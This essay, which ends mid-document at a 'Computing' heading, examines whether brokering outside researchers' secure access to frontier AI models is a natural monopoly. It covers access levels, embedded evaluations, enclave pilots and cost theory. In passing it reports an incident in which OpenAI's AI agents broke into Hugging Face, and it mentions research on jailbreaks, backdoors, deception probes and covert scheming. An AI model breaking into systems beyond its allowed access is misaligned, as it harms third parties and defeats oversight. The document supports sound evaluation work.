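# Natural monopoly and secure researcher access to frontier AI models

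## How outside researchers reach closed AI models, and what a broker would do

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models, and are usually large language models. A small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Outside researchers study these models to find out whether they are dangerous, how they work internally and whether their safety measures hold. Deeper study requires a secure place to work, background checks and legal agreements with the company, all of which cost money. An access broker is an organisation that would handle these requirements for many researchers and several developers at once. Economists call a service a natural monopoly when one supplier can provide it more cheaply than two or more could, as with water mains. Anyone who would fund, regulate or use a broker has reason to care whether access to AI models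 is a natural monopoly.

### Why the models are closed

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it answers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls a model open if anyone can download its weights. People can reach a closed model only through an interface the developer controls, such as a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to the model.

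Developers have a commercial reason to keep a model's weights private, since a rival who obtained them would have the product. They also have safety reasons: they can't recall the weights once others have copied them, and anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Giving researchers more limited access reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. Hurel and colleagues, who consulted 39 experts and had Google's support, list seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended.

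### What the public service leaves out

Anyone with a paid account can question a released model, and that is enough for plenty of useful research. Safety testing often requires more, partly because a tester who waits for the release can find a dangerous ability only once the public already has it. The public version also has safeguards. It is trained to decline certain requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen what goes in and out. When such a model fails to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it is unable to or is refusing. A "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse, gives a much better idea of what the model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on the number of requests per account can also leave a tester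 with too few answers for reliable statistics.

Other researchers study what happens inside a model. They need its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs, which a chat window does not show.

Some research questions are about the company as much as the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, analysed internal data that Anthropic gave it over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and interviewed the company's staff. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also judged that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. Researchers could not have reached either finding by querying a public model. Anthropic's redactions limited the detail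 METR could publish.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues proposed a scale in January 2026 so that testers, companies and officials could describe the depth of an examination in the same terms. It combines how much of the model an outsider can access with how much the developer discloses about the training data, the settings of the deployed product, the results of internal tests and the safety measures.

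| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Example of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send inputs and read outputs | Minimal | Ask a helpful-only version for help with a cyberattack before release, and grade the replies |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also some internal signals, and retraining on the tester's own data | Substantial | Retrain the model on a small specialist dataset to see whether a hidden ability surfaces |
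| AL3 | White-box: full view of the internal activity, with freedom to alter it | Comprehensive | Search the activations for a pattern that accompanies lying |

At AL1 the tester may also see the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering, which help the tester tell whether the model refused a task or failed at it. But testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the results depend on how cleverly they write their prompts. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that someone has planted in a model).

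AL2 adds, among other things, log-probabilities, which are the scores a model gives to each candidate for the next word. To be 95 per cent confident that a model gives a particular harmful answer, word for word, less than once in 10,000 tries, a tester who can only sample would need about 30,000 tries without seeing it. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate the chance of that exact answer in one pass by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. The scores also pose a risk to the developer, because an outsider with enough of them can infer details of the model's architecture, such as the width of its layers.

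At AL3, researchers can read all of the model's internal activity, change it mid-computation, and retrain the model towards their own objective. For example, they might train a probe, a small program that reads the activations, to recognise the pattern behind dishonest answers, then suppress that pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which attacks using this level of access revealed dangerous abilities that questioning the model had missed. A leak would also do the most damage at AL3, because a skilled outsider might recover some of the weights. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping the model on their own servers and giving researchers access through an API, or by having them work on site.

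The scale is a proposal. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give outside testers "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues believe their levels match the code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative". They also treat time as a separate limit on what testers can learn. The code sets a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations, while the outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had a week.

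### The arrangements of late 2026

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its US counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made voluntary testing agreements with developers and tested models before release. In 2025 the US government shifted the centre's work towards national security, including the study of adversaries' AI systems.

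In the autumn of 2026 a deeper form of access emerged, called embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company. It was a response to an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had six days on site in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they rated well below a human's. In September the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders access comparable to an employee's.

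Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun work on those terms. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same view of internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

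Few other evaluators get as much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, with METR at the top. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

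OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months, looking at whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is to search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
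- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which specialises in the internals of models, will help to monitor training runs, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Several safety researchers objected that this fell well short of the September promise. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, and no assessor can read the company's internal messages, as Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The critics are right about the limits on access, since Transluce's own announcement describes its access as not comparable to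 an employee's.

Nearly all of these are deals between two parties. Anthropic has announced work with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and OpenAI with its four assessors. That makes seven relationships between two developers and six outside organisations, with METR working with both companies on different terms. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, criticises the company for being able to set a different scope and length for each assessor. Some variation makes sense, because a study of training runs needs different material from a study of test quality. But both sides have to settle confidentiality, redaction and staffing again for every deal.

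The closest thing to a joint arrangement is the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. METR used this access for its own evaluation, though, and did not provide it to other researchers.

Payment varies as much as access does. METR is funded by donations and takes no fee from developers, though they give it free use of their models. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI either. Anthropic is paying Accenture, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

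### What an access broker would do

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows the work behind a single deal. OpenAI reviews each member of the Transluce team and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. The two organisations negotiated their own agreement on what Transluce may see and publish. OpenAI supplies the devices, workspace, computing power and a point of contact. Disagreements that the contact cannot settle go to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of its foundation's board.

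A broker would do those four jobs as a standing service. It would vet the researchers, hold the contracts, run the secure environment and deal with the developer on their behalf. Unlike an evaluator such as METR, it would not do the research or judge the model.

Suppose three researchers at a university have built a probe that catches deception in small open models, and they want to know whether it works on an unreleased frontier model. This is AL3 work. They send the broker a project description. The broker checks their identities, employers, funding and conflicts of interest, and trains them in handling confidential material. If they come back a year later to study another company's model, the broker can reuse most of those checks, provided the other company trusts them.

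The broker already has a framework agreement with the developer on confidentiality, liability, ownership of results and the right to publish. The researchers sign the broker's standard contract and a short document on the scope of their project. The broker then opens a workspace where their probe can run on the model, logs what they do, and checks the results for pieces of the weights or hazardous text before releasing them. If the probe fails because the model's layers have an unexpected format, or the developer wants a paragraph redacted, the broker's staff take it up with their contact at the developer. They close the researchers' accounts when the project ends.

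None of this would oblige a developer to open a model, but it could make agreeing to do so easier. A company that gives deep access has to build safeguards around it, and Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may lack staff with the experience or time to do that.

A broker also reduces the number of agreements needed if there are enough developers and research groups. If each of *d* developers deals separately with each of *r* research groups, they need *d* × *r* agreements, but through one broker they need *d* + *r*. Five developers and 40 groups would need 200 agreements without a broker and 45 with one. The two developers and six organisations with announced deals in late 2026 would need eight agreements through a broker, one more than the seven relationships they already have. On this count, a broker makes sense only if many more researchers are to get access than have it now.

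### Enclaves and attestation

A broker that served several developers would hold material from competing companies. Charnock and colleagues raise a related worry, that evaluators may unintentionally carry know-how from one client to the next. One technical answer is the secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so even the machine's operator sees only scrambled data. To show a remote developer that the enclave is genuine and running the right program, the hardware produces an attestation, a signed report that includes a fingerprint of the software. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if a single character of the code changes, and the signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The developer checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the program both sides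 approved, and only then releases the key that unlocks the model. The researchers can make the same check before they send in tests they want to keep private, so neither side sees the other's secrets. A "double-blind" pilot tried this approach in 2026.

An enclave's encryption will not stop approved code from copying the weights into its results, so somebody still has to review the code and the output. Enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues expect that such privacy tools must handle very large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale.

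### Four kinds of cost

A bakery is enough to explain the vocabulary. A baker buys an oven for $20,000 and spends $1 on flour, power and labour for each loaf. The oven is a fixed cost: it stays the same however many loaves the baker sells. The marginal cost, the cost of one more loaf, is $1. The average cost is the total divided by the number of loaves, which for a fixed cost *F*, a constant marginal cost *c* and an output *q* comes to

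average cost = *F*/*q* + *c*.

The average cost is $3 a loaf at 10,000 loaves and $1.50 at 40,000. If the baker leaves the business and sells the oven for $12,000, the remaining $8,000 is a sunk cost, meaning one that cannot be recovered. A fixed cost is not always sunk, because a baker who rented an oven by the month would have a fixed cost every month but could stop renting.

A broker's unit of output is a research project. The costs of building the secure environment and negotiating the framework agreements are fixed or nearly fixed, while the costs of vetting one more team and inspecting its results are marginal. The broker could resell its servers, but it could not recover the legal fees it paid for a contract with a developer.

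The large sums companies have published for similar work are not estimates of a broker's costs. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That money is for the capacity to evaluate models, but a broker would leave evaluation to the researchers.

If most of a broker's costs are fixed, a second broker would have to duplicate them, and researchers or their funders would pay for both. If most of its costs grow with the number of projects, two brokers would cost little more than one, and researchers could choose between them. The first question is therefore whether one broker could handle the projects researchers would actually bring for less than several could. If so, the next questions are how that broker would behave, whether the threat of a rival would be enough to restrain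 it, and what researchers would lose in fees, service quality and speed if it were not.

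## What makes a service a natural monopoly

Economists have an exact test for whether one supplier would be cheaper than several. Let *C*(*q*) be the lowest cost at which a single supplier can produce an output *q*, such as a number of research projects. Costs are subadditive at *q* if

*C*(*q*) < *C*(*q*₁) + *C*(*q*₂) + … + *C*(*q*ₙ)

for every way of dividing *q* among two or more suppliers. A service is a natural monopoly when its costs are subadditive at the output customers demand.

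A service is a natural monopoly at a given level of output only if one provider can supply that output at a lower cost than any combination of several providers. Suppose one broker could handle 40 projects for less than two brokers with 20 each, but a broker with 30 and another with 10 could do it for less still. Brokering would then not be a natural monopoly at 40 projects. It might still be one at 20, because the test applies to each level of output separately.

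The test also assumes that every supplier is well run. The MIT economist Joskow (2007) notes in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly* that the cost function describes a firm that produces as cheaply as the technology allows and has had time to adjust its equipment to its output. A wasteful sole supplier can therefore cost more than two efficient ones, even where costs are subadditive.

### From Mill to Baumol

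Joskow follows a 1982 history by William Sharkey in crediting the term "natural monopoly" to John Stuart Mill, who used it in 1848. Mill was partly explaining why jewellers, physicians and lawyers earned so much. He thought their scarce abilities protected them from competition without help from the law, and that the need for large amounts of capital also protected some businesses, such as gas and water companies.

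In 1902 Thomas Farrer associated natural monopoly with essential products that could not be stored, and in 1937 Richard Ely added a high ratio of fixed to variable costs. Joskow objects that such lists of conditions confuse whether a single supplier would be cheapest with whether an unregulated market would end up with a single supplier. For example, two firms can survive for years in a market that one could serve for less.

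William Baumol settled the definition of natural monopoly in 1977 by tying it to subadditivity. In 1982 he, John Panzar and Robert Willig published a book that applied the idea to firms with many products. They also worked out when a sole supplier could charge sustainable prices, which cover its costs and leave rivals no profitable way to enter the market. In *Contestable Markets*, his address as outgoing president of the American Economic Association, Baumol called the work an "uprising" in the theory of industry structure.

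### Falling average cost

The simplest cause of natural monopoly is a fixed cost. If each supplier pays *F* to set up and *c* for each project, completing *q* projects costs *F* + *cq* with one supplier and 2*F* + *cq* with two. One supplier is therefore always cheaper by *F*.

More generally, costs are subadditive whenever average cost falls all the way up to *q*. Any supplier that produces only part of *q* then has a higher average cost than one that produces all of it, so any split raises the total cost. Economists call this fall in average cost economies of scale. Marginal cost does not have to fall as well. It stays at *c* in the example above, and Joskow says that definitions based on falling marginal cost are wrong.

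Costs can be subadditive whether a second supplier would add a lot to the total or very little. With a fixed cost of 100 per supplier and a marginal cost of 5 per project, ten projects cost 150 with one supplier and 250 with two, which is two-thirds more. A thousand projects cost 5,100 with one supplier and 5,200 with two, which is about 2 per cent more. Both cases are natural monopolies, but the extra cost of a second supplier is large enough to matter much only in the first.

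### Rising average cost

A single supplier can also be cheapest after its average cost has started to rise. Suppose that

*C*(*q*) = *F* + *aq* + *bq*²,

where the last term stands for costs that grow faster than output, perhaps because a bigger organisation is harder to coordinate. Average cost is *F*/*q* + *a* + *bq*. The fixed cost per project falls as output grows while the coordination cost per project rises, and average cost is lowest where the two are equal, at *q* = √(*F*/*b*).

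Now divide the same output between two suppliers. Equal shares are cheapest, because each supplier's marginal cost rises with its output. Together they spend 2*F* + *aq* + *bq*²/2. One supplier is cheaper as long as

*F* + *aq* + *bq*² < 2*F* + *aq* + *bq*²/2,

which simplifies to *q* < √(2*F*/*b*). The ordinary cost per project, *a*, drops out because somebody has to pay it for every project either way.

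With *F* = 100 and *b* = 1, average cost is lowest at 10 projects, but one supplier remains cheaper than two up to 14.1 projects. The table uses *a* = 5 and, for two suppliers, the cheapest split into whole projects.

| Projects | Cost with one supplier | Average cost with one supplier | Cost with two suppliers | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 30.0 | 238 | One |
| 10 | 250 | 25.0 | 300 | One |
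| 12 | 304 | 25.3 | 332 | One |
| 14 | 366 | 26.1 | 368 | One |
| 15 | 400 | 26.7 | 388 | Two |
| 20 | 600 | 30.0 | 500 | Two |

At 12 projects, a second supplier would cut coordination costs by 72 but add a fixed cost of 100, so one supplier is cheaper. At 20 projects, it would cut coordination costs by 200, which is more than the added 100. Joskow makes the same point with the function *C* = 1 + *q*², whose average cost is lowest at an output of 1 but which remains subadditive up to √2, or about 1.41.

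The same algebra gives the cheapest number of suppliers, which depends on the number of projects as well as on costs. Moving from *n* to *n* + 1 suppliers lowers total cost once output exceeds √(*n*(*n* + 1)*F*/*b*). In the example, two suppliers are cheapest from about 14 projects to about 24, and three from there to about 35.

### Several services at once

A broker would sell more than one service. Access to Anthropic's models and access to OpenAI's are different services, and so are questioning a model and inspecting its internals. With two services the cost depends on both outputs, and economists write it *C*(*q*₁, *q*₂). There are economies of scope if one supplier can provide both more cheaply than two specialists could:

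*C*(*q*₁, *q*₂) < *C*(*q*₁, 0) + *C*(0, *q*₂).

In an invented example with two developers, a broker serving either one alone would spend 100. A joint broker that reused its background checks and secure environment might spend 130 to serve both, which gives economies of scope. But the developers are competitors. If they insisted on separate staff, separate systems and an auditor to monitor the separation, the joint broker might spend 210, and two specialist brokers would be cheaper at 200 in total.

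Economies of scale in each service do not settle the matter, as one of Sharkey's examples shows:

*C* = *q*₁ + *q*₂ + (*q*₁*q*₂)^(1/3).

Producing 8 units of each service costs 20. Producing 16 of each costs about 38, which is less than double, so larger suppliers have lower average costs. The extra cost per unit of each service also falls as its output grows. With 8 units of the second service, adding 8 units of the first costs 1.50 a unit, and adding 64 instead costs about 1.13 a unit. But costs are not subadditive, because two specialists could produce the original 8 and 8 for 16 instead of 20. They avoid the last term of the cost function, which is a penalty for producing both services together.

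Economies of scope are necessary for subadditivity when a supplier offers several services. They are also sufficient if the average extra cost of each service falls as its output grows. A broker's average extra costs could easily fall in this way without the broker having economies of scope, because sharing contracts and checks between developers saves money only if the developers accept it.

### The Bell System dispute

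The best-known attempt to test a real company for subadditivity concerned AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the American telephone network. When the US Justice Department sued to break the company up, AT&T argued that it was a natural monopoly. The economists David Evans and James Heckman examined that argument for the government and described their method in a 1983 book chapter and in *A Test for Subadditivity of the Cost Function* (Evans and Heckman, 1984).

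Evans and Heckman had data from 1947 to 1977 on Bell's costs, its technology, and the prices it paid for capital, labour and materials. AT&T's experts had combined all its services into a single output, but Evans and Heckman separated local calls from long-distance calls. They fitted a translog cost function, which treats the logarithm of cost as a quadratic function of the logarithms of the variables that affect it. This function can take many shapes but has many coefficients. They had to estimate 21, even after imposing standard restrictions from economic theory that their own statistical tests rejected.

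A complete test would compare Bell with every possible set of smaller companies, but nobody had data on a company that carried only a handful of calls. Evans and Heckman therefore considered only splits into two companies that resembled Bell at some point in its recorded history. Each company had to provide at least as much of each service as Bell had in its smallest year, and its mix of local and long-distance calls had to fall within the range Bell had recorded. By 1958 Bell was large enough to divide this way, so they ran the test for each year from 1958 to 1977.

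A test that compares only the ways of splitting output among firms that fall within the observed data can refute natural monopoly but cannot establish it. One cheaper split is enough to show that costs are not subadditive, but if the test finds none, a cheaper split may still exist outside the data.

Evans and Heckman found that, in every year they studied, some way of dividing Bell's calls between two companies would have cost less than having one company carry them all. In 1961 the saving would have been between 8 and 25 per cent, depending on how the companies divided the calls, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out no saving. The largest possible saving was 13 per cent in 1958 and 59 per cent in 1976. Evans and Heckman rejected the claim that Bell was a natural monopoly.

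Charnes, Cooper and Sueyoshi (1988), in *More on Breaking Up Bell*, reached the opposite result from the same published data and the same type of formula. They fitted a curve along the bottom of the data instead of through the middle, as Evans and Heckman had done, reasoning that a cost function should describe the lowest achievable cost. They estimated that splitting Bell would have raised costs in all 20 years, by at least 11 per cent in 1958 and at least 86 per cent in 1974. They also found that the published figures measured total costs in 1967 prices and input prices relative to 1961.

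In a reply that Charnes and colleagues reprinted, Evans and Heckman argued that the mismatch in base years made no difference to the test. They attributed the disagreement to the choice of which restrictions to impose and whether to correct for serial correlation, the tendency of an error in one year to carry over into the next. To show this, they ran several versions, and the results for 1975 were far apart.

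| Method | Estimated saving from the best split of Bell into two, 1975 |
|---|---|
| Evans and Heckman, original estimate | 45% |
| Charnes and colleagues, 1988 article | −80% |
| Charnes and colleagues, earlier version with corrected data | 26% |
| Ordinary regression on total cost only, no correction for serial correlation | −553% |
| The same regression with the correction | 63% |

The fourth estimate implies that two companies would have cost six and a half times as much as one, but its margin of error is very large. Evans and Heckman conceded that the data were uninformative unless economists added assumptions. Part of their defence was that AT&T had made the claim and so had the legal burden of proving it. Charnes and colleagues were not satisfied, and wrote that they had spent most of a summer failing to reproduce some of the earlier estimates.

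Other economists suspected the translog formula itself. Roller (1990), in *Proper Quadratic Cost Functions with an Application to the Bell System*, pointed out that such flexible formulas often break basic rules over wide ranges of output, implying, for instance, that a company could cut its total cost by producing more. Roller required the cost function to follow these rules over the range in question. When researchers reran the subadditivity test on Bell with that requirement, the data were fully consistent with natural monopoly.

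None of this establishes whether Bell was a natural monopoly, but it shows that 31 smoothly rising annual figures are weak evidence about companies that never existed. An access broker would have no cost history, so applying the test to one requires building up the cost function item by item.

### Market share, network effects and legal monopoly

In 1969 the legal scholar Richard Posner, whom Joskow quotes, defined natural monopoly by the relationship between demand and the technology of supply, regardless of the number of sellers. A company can hold most of a market because it arrived first, bought its rivals or makes a better product, but none of these shows that one supplier could serve the whole market at the lowest cost. A market with five sellers may still be a natural monopoly, with customers paying for four unnecessary sets of fixed costs.

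A legal monopoly exists because a government keeps others out. Governments have often protected services they believed were natural monopolies, such as electricity and water supply. But Joskow points out that American regulators also controlled prices and entry in trucking and airlines, which were clearly not natural monopolies. A private contract can have a similar effect. If a developer agreed to deal with only one broker, that broker would be the only route to the developer's models, whatever its costs.

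Network effects work through demand. A product has them if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a social network does. They can lead customers to gather around one supplier even when several could serve them just as cheaply. A broker might have network effects, since researchers would prefer the one that most developers had joined, and developers would prefer the one that most researchers used. That could leave only one broker, whether or not that was the cheapest arrangement. A growing network can also affect costs. As Posner noted, the average cost per telephone subscriber may rise as more people join, but one company may still be able to connect them all for less than two could.

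### Changes in demand and technology

A service can stop being a natural monopoly through growth in demand alone, and become one again if demand falls. In the earlier example, one supplier is cheapest at 12 projects a year, but two are cheapest at 20.

New technology can have the same effect. Railways had a large cost advantage over other land transport in the late nineteenth century, but lost much of it when trucking spread in the 1920s. Mobile telephones later gave customers an alternative to the single telephone line into the house. Regulation can outlast the conditions that justified it, because a regulator that protects a sole supplier also keeps out the rivals who would show that the protection is no longer needed.

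### The argument over AI models

Lawyers and economists are debating whether developing AI models is a natural monopoly. In 2022 the legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued that machine learning has the cost structure of one. Training a model is expensive and answering a query is cheap, so the average computing cost per query falls as more people use the model. He added that the first company to attract users also collects data from them, which it can use to improve its model and attract more users.

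In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept that training is expensive and queries are cheap, but deny that this makes AI a natural monopoly. By their figures, training GPT-5 may have cost around $1 billion, while running OpenAI's models for its users cost perhaps $5 billion and the company expected more than $13 billion in revenue for 2025. They conclude that a fixed cost this small relative to the market does not shut rivals out.

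That is a good reason to expect several companies to survive, but costs could still be subadditive. If a second company had to spend another $1 billion on training to share the same customers, the total cost would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion, so one company could serve them for about a seventh less. Revenue of $13 billion could cover both companies' costs if competition did not cut prices too far. The cheapest number of suppliers can therefore differ from the number a market will support, as Joskow points out.

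Goldstein and Salib also point to limits on capacity. If one factory can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants, a second factory is wasteful. But if demand exceeds the first factory's capacity, a rival may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the original owner could. The comparison does not fit training very well, because a developer that runs out of capacity can copy its trained model onto more computers without training it again, while a factory owner has to pay for another factory. Subadditivity would fail only if a developer's other costs rose steeply enough with its size to outweigh the saving on training.

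Goldstein and Salib's argument from falling costs is stronger. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, which would cut it to an eighth in two years. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model for just over $5 million. Critics say DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research behind the model, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's does too. They argue that if the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months, a second railway would still have been wasteful in a sense, but the waste would soon have been too small to matter.

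For a model of a given quality, AI development may well be a natural monopoly in the strict sense that its costs are subadditive, meaning one developer could supply the market for less than several could. Goldstein and Salib make a good case that the waste from duplicated work is small and shrinking, and that innovation by competing developers is worth more than the duplication costs.

Differences in customers' tastes also help keep several companies in business. Some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's. Others use one for code and the other for mathematics, and may pay for both. Goldstein and Salib argue that user data now contributes little to network effects, because developers improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. They acknowledge that user data could become important again if AI has to learn practical trades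 by guiding people through the work.

### Selling models and brokering access

Goldstein and Salib confine their argument to the market for general-purpose models and set aside related markets such as chips and cloud computing. Brokering researchers' access to models is also a separate service, with its own customers and costs. It can therefore be a natural monopoly even if AI developers compete, just as airlines can compete in a country with only one sensible place for an airport.

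The main reasons for doubting a monopoly in AI models are weak when applied to brokers. A broker's fixed costs are mostly the work of lawyers, security staff and administrators, and no trend like the one in training costs suggests they will halve every eight months. A broker would also spread its fixed costs over far fewer people, since its customers would be research groups, while ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users. Models that trail the leaders are also less useful to researchers than to ordinary customers. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet can switch to a free model that is six months behind, but a researcher who wants to know whether a particular unreleased model deceives its users has to examine that model.

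Other features of brokering make it less likely to be a natural monopoly. Vetting and review take skilled people's time on every project, and the cost of that time could come to outweigh the fixed costs. Some developers may also refuse to share a broker with their competitors, which would remove the economies of scope.

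## What secure access costs, item by item

An access broker has no accounts to study, so its cost function has to come from a list of what it would pay for. Some bills would arrive as soon as it opened. Others would grow with the number of developers it connected, the number of researchers it vetted or the number of projects it ran. Its yearly cost is then roughly

*C* = *F* + *Kd* + *Vn* + *Pq*,

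where *F* is the cost of the broker's platform, *K* the cost of connecting each of its *d* developers, *V* the cost of vetting each of its *n* researchers, and *P* the cost of running each of its *q* projects.

A single broker can save money only on costs that a second broker would repeat.

| Cost | What it grows with | Would a second broker repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the enclave software | Nothing, once it exists | No, if the software is free to copy |
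| Installing, reviewing and running the platform (*F*) | The number of brokers | Yes |
| Framework agreement and technical connection (*K*) | Developers connected | Yes, for each developer that works with both |
| Checks on identity, funding and conflicts of interest, and training (*V*) | Researchers vetted | Only for researchers who use both |
| Code review, computing and checks on results (*P*) | Projects run | No |

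### The 2024 pilot

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes free software for analysing data that its owners want to keep private, ran an early test of an enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes what each party had to do.

Anthropic and the institute each set up a small group of servers and changed their firewalls to let the other parties connect. Each then loaded the asset it wanted to protect and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. The enclave ran on a machine rented from Microsoft with one NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) used to run large AI models. A researcher wrote test code against the mock versions and submitted it with rules on how the code could use the real assets and who would receive the results. Staff at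 both organisations read the code and approved it. The enclave then fetched both assets, ran the code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

The pilot put no real secrets at risk. It used GPT-2, a small model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential tests.

Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets, computing and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4 per cent. People spent the other 27 minutes or so preparing and approving the computation.

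A real project would need far more of the reviewers' time. They had to approve only five questions for a model whose design was public, and nobody was trying to change the model's internals, as a researcher with AL3 access would. The 28 minutes also exclude setting up the servers and getting permission inside each organisation. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues meant to assess how long those permissions took but published no figure.

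### The 2026 double-blind test

In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind and OpenMined ran a similar test with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it on 27 August. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on audits of AI developers, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the cheapest model in its family. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed and covered hazards such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts.

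For the AVERI test, Google's model ran on a single H100 inside an enclave in Google's own cloud. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score, so the test is evidence about the method but not about the model's safety.

Both sides had code they did not want to show the other. Google's code for running the model contains trade secrets, and an evaluator's grading code may too. But any such code breaks down into elementary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, which reveal nothing. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a method that lets each side black out parts of its code, provided that a program confirms the hidden parts use only operations on an approved list. Because none of these operations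 can send data out of the enclave, the other side can approve the code without reading the hidden parts.

The test fell short of this design in three ways. First, Gemini relied on some of Google's proprietary functions, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect all the code. AVERI accepted this limitation. Second, outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that its fingerprint matched the published source code, because each build uses private signing keys. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

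Google's part in the attestation weakens the guarantee the most. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude. Here Google both ran the cloud and owned the model, so AVERI relied on Google to vouch for a machine that was supposed to hide its prompts from Google. Isaac and colleagues wrote that Google could not see the prompts, which is true only if Google's attestation service and its uninspected code behaved as described. In the 2024 pilot, Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the enclave, and neither company owned the model or the questions.

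A broker could arrange independent verification, and much of the technology for it exists. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that runs models in enclaves on ordinary commercial hardware and lets users check each source of trust separately. Persuading a developer to load its model onto another company's cloud would probably be harder. If Google insisted on its own cloud and another developer on a different one, the broker would have to maintain enclaves on both, which would add to the cost of connecting each developer.

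Trask, Messing and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is now "the procedural overhead and human coordination required for legal agreements and code review" rather than computing. They don't report how many hours or how much money the parties spent on that work, and there is no invoice from AVERI because it took no payment. As a rough sign of the effort, 30 people from five organisations signed the technical report on a test that needed one GPU.

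The finding fits earlier work. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, which reports on interviews and workshops with AI companies, auditors and academics between 2021 and 2023, already focused on how organisations could coordinate, review and share responsibility for work in an enclave.

### Computing

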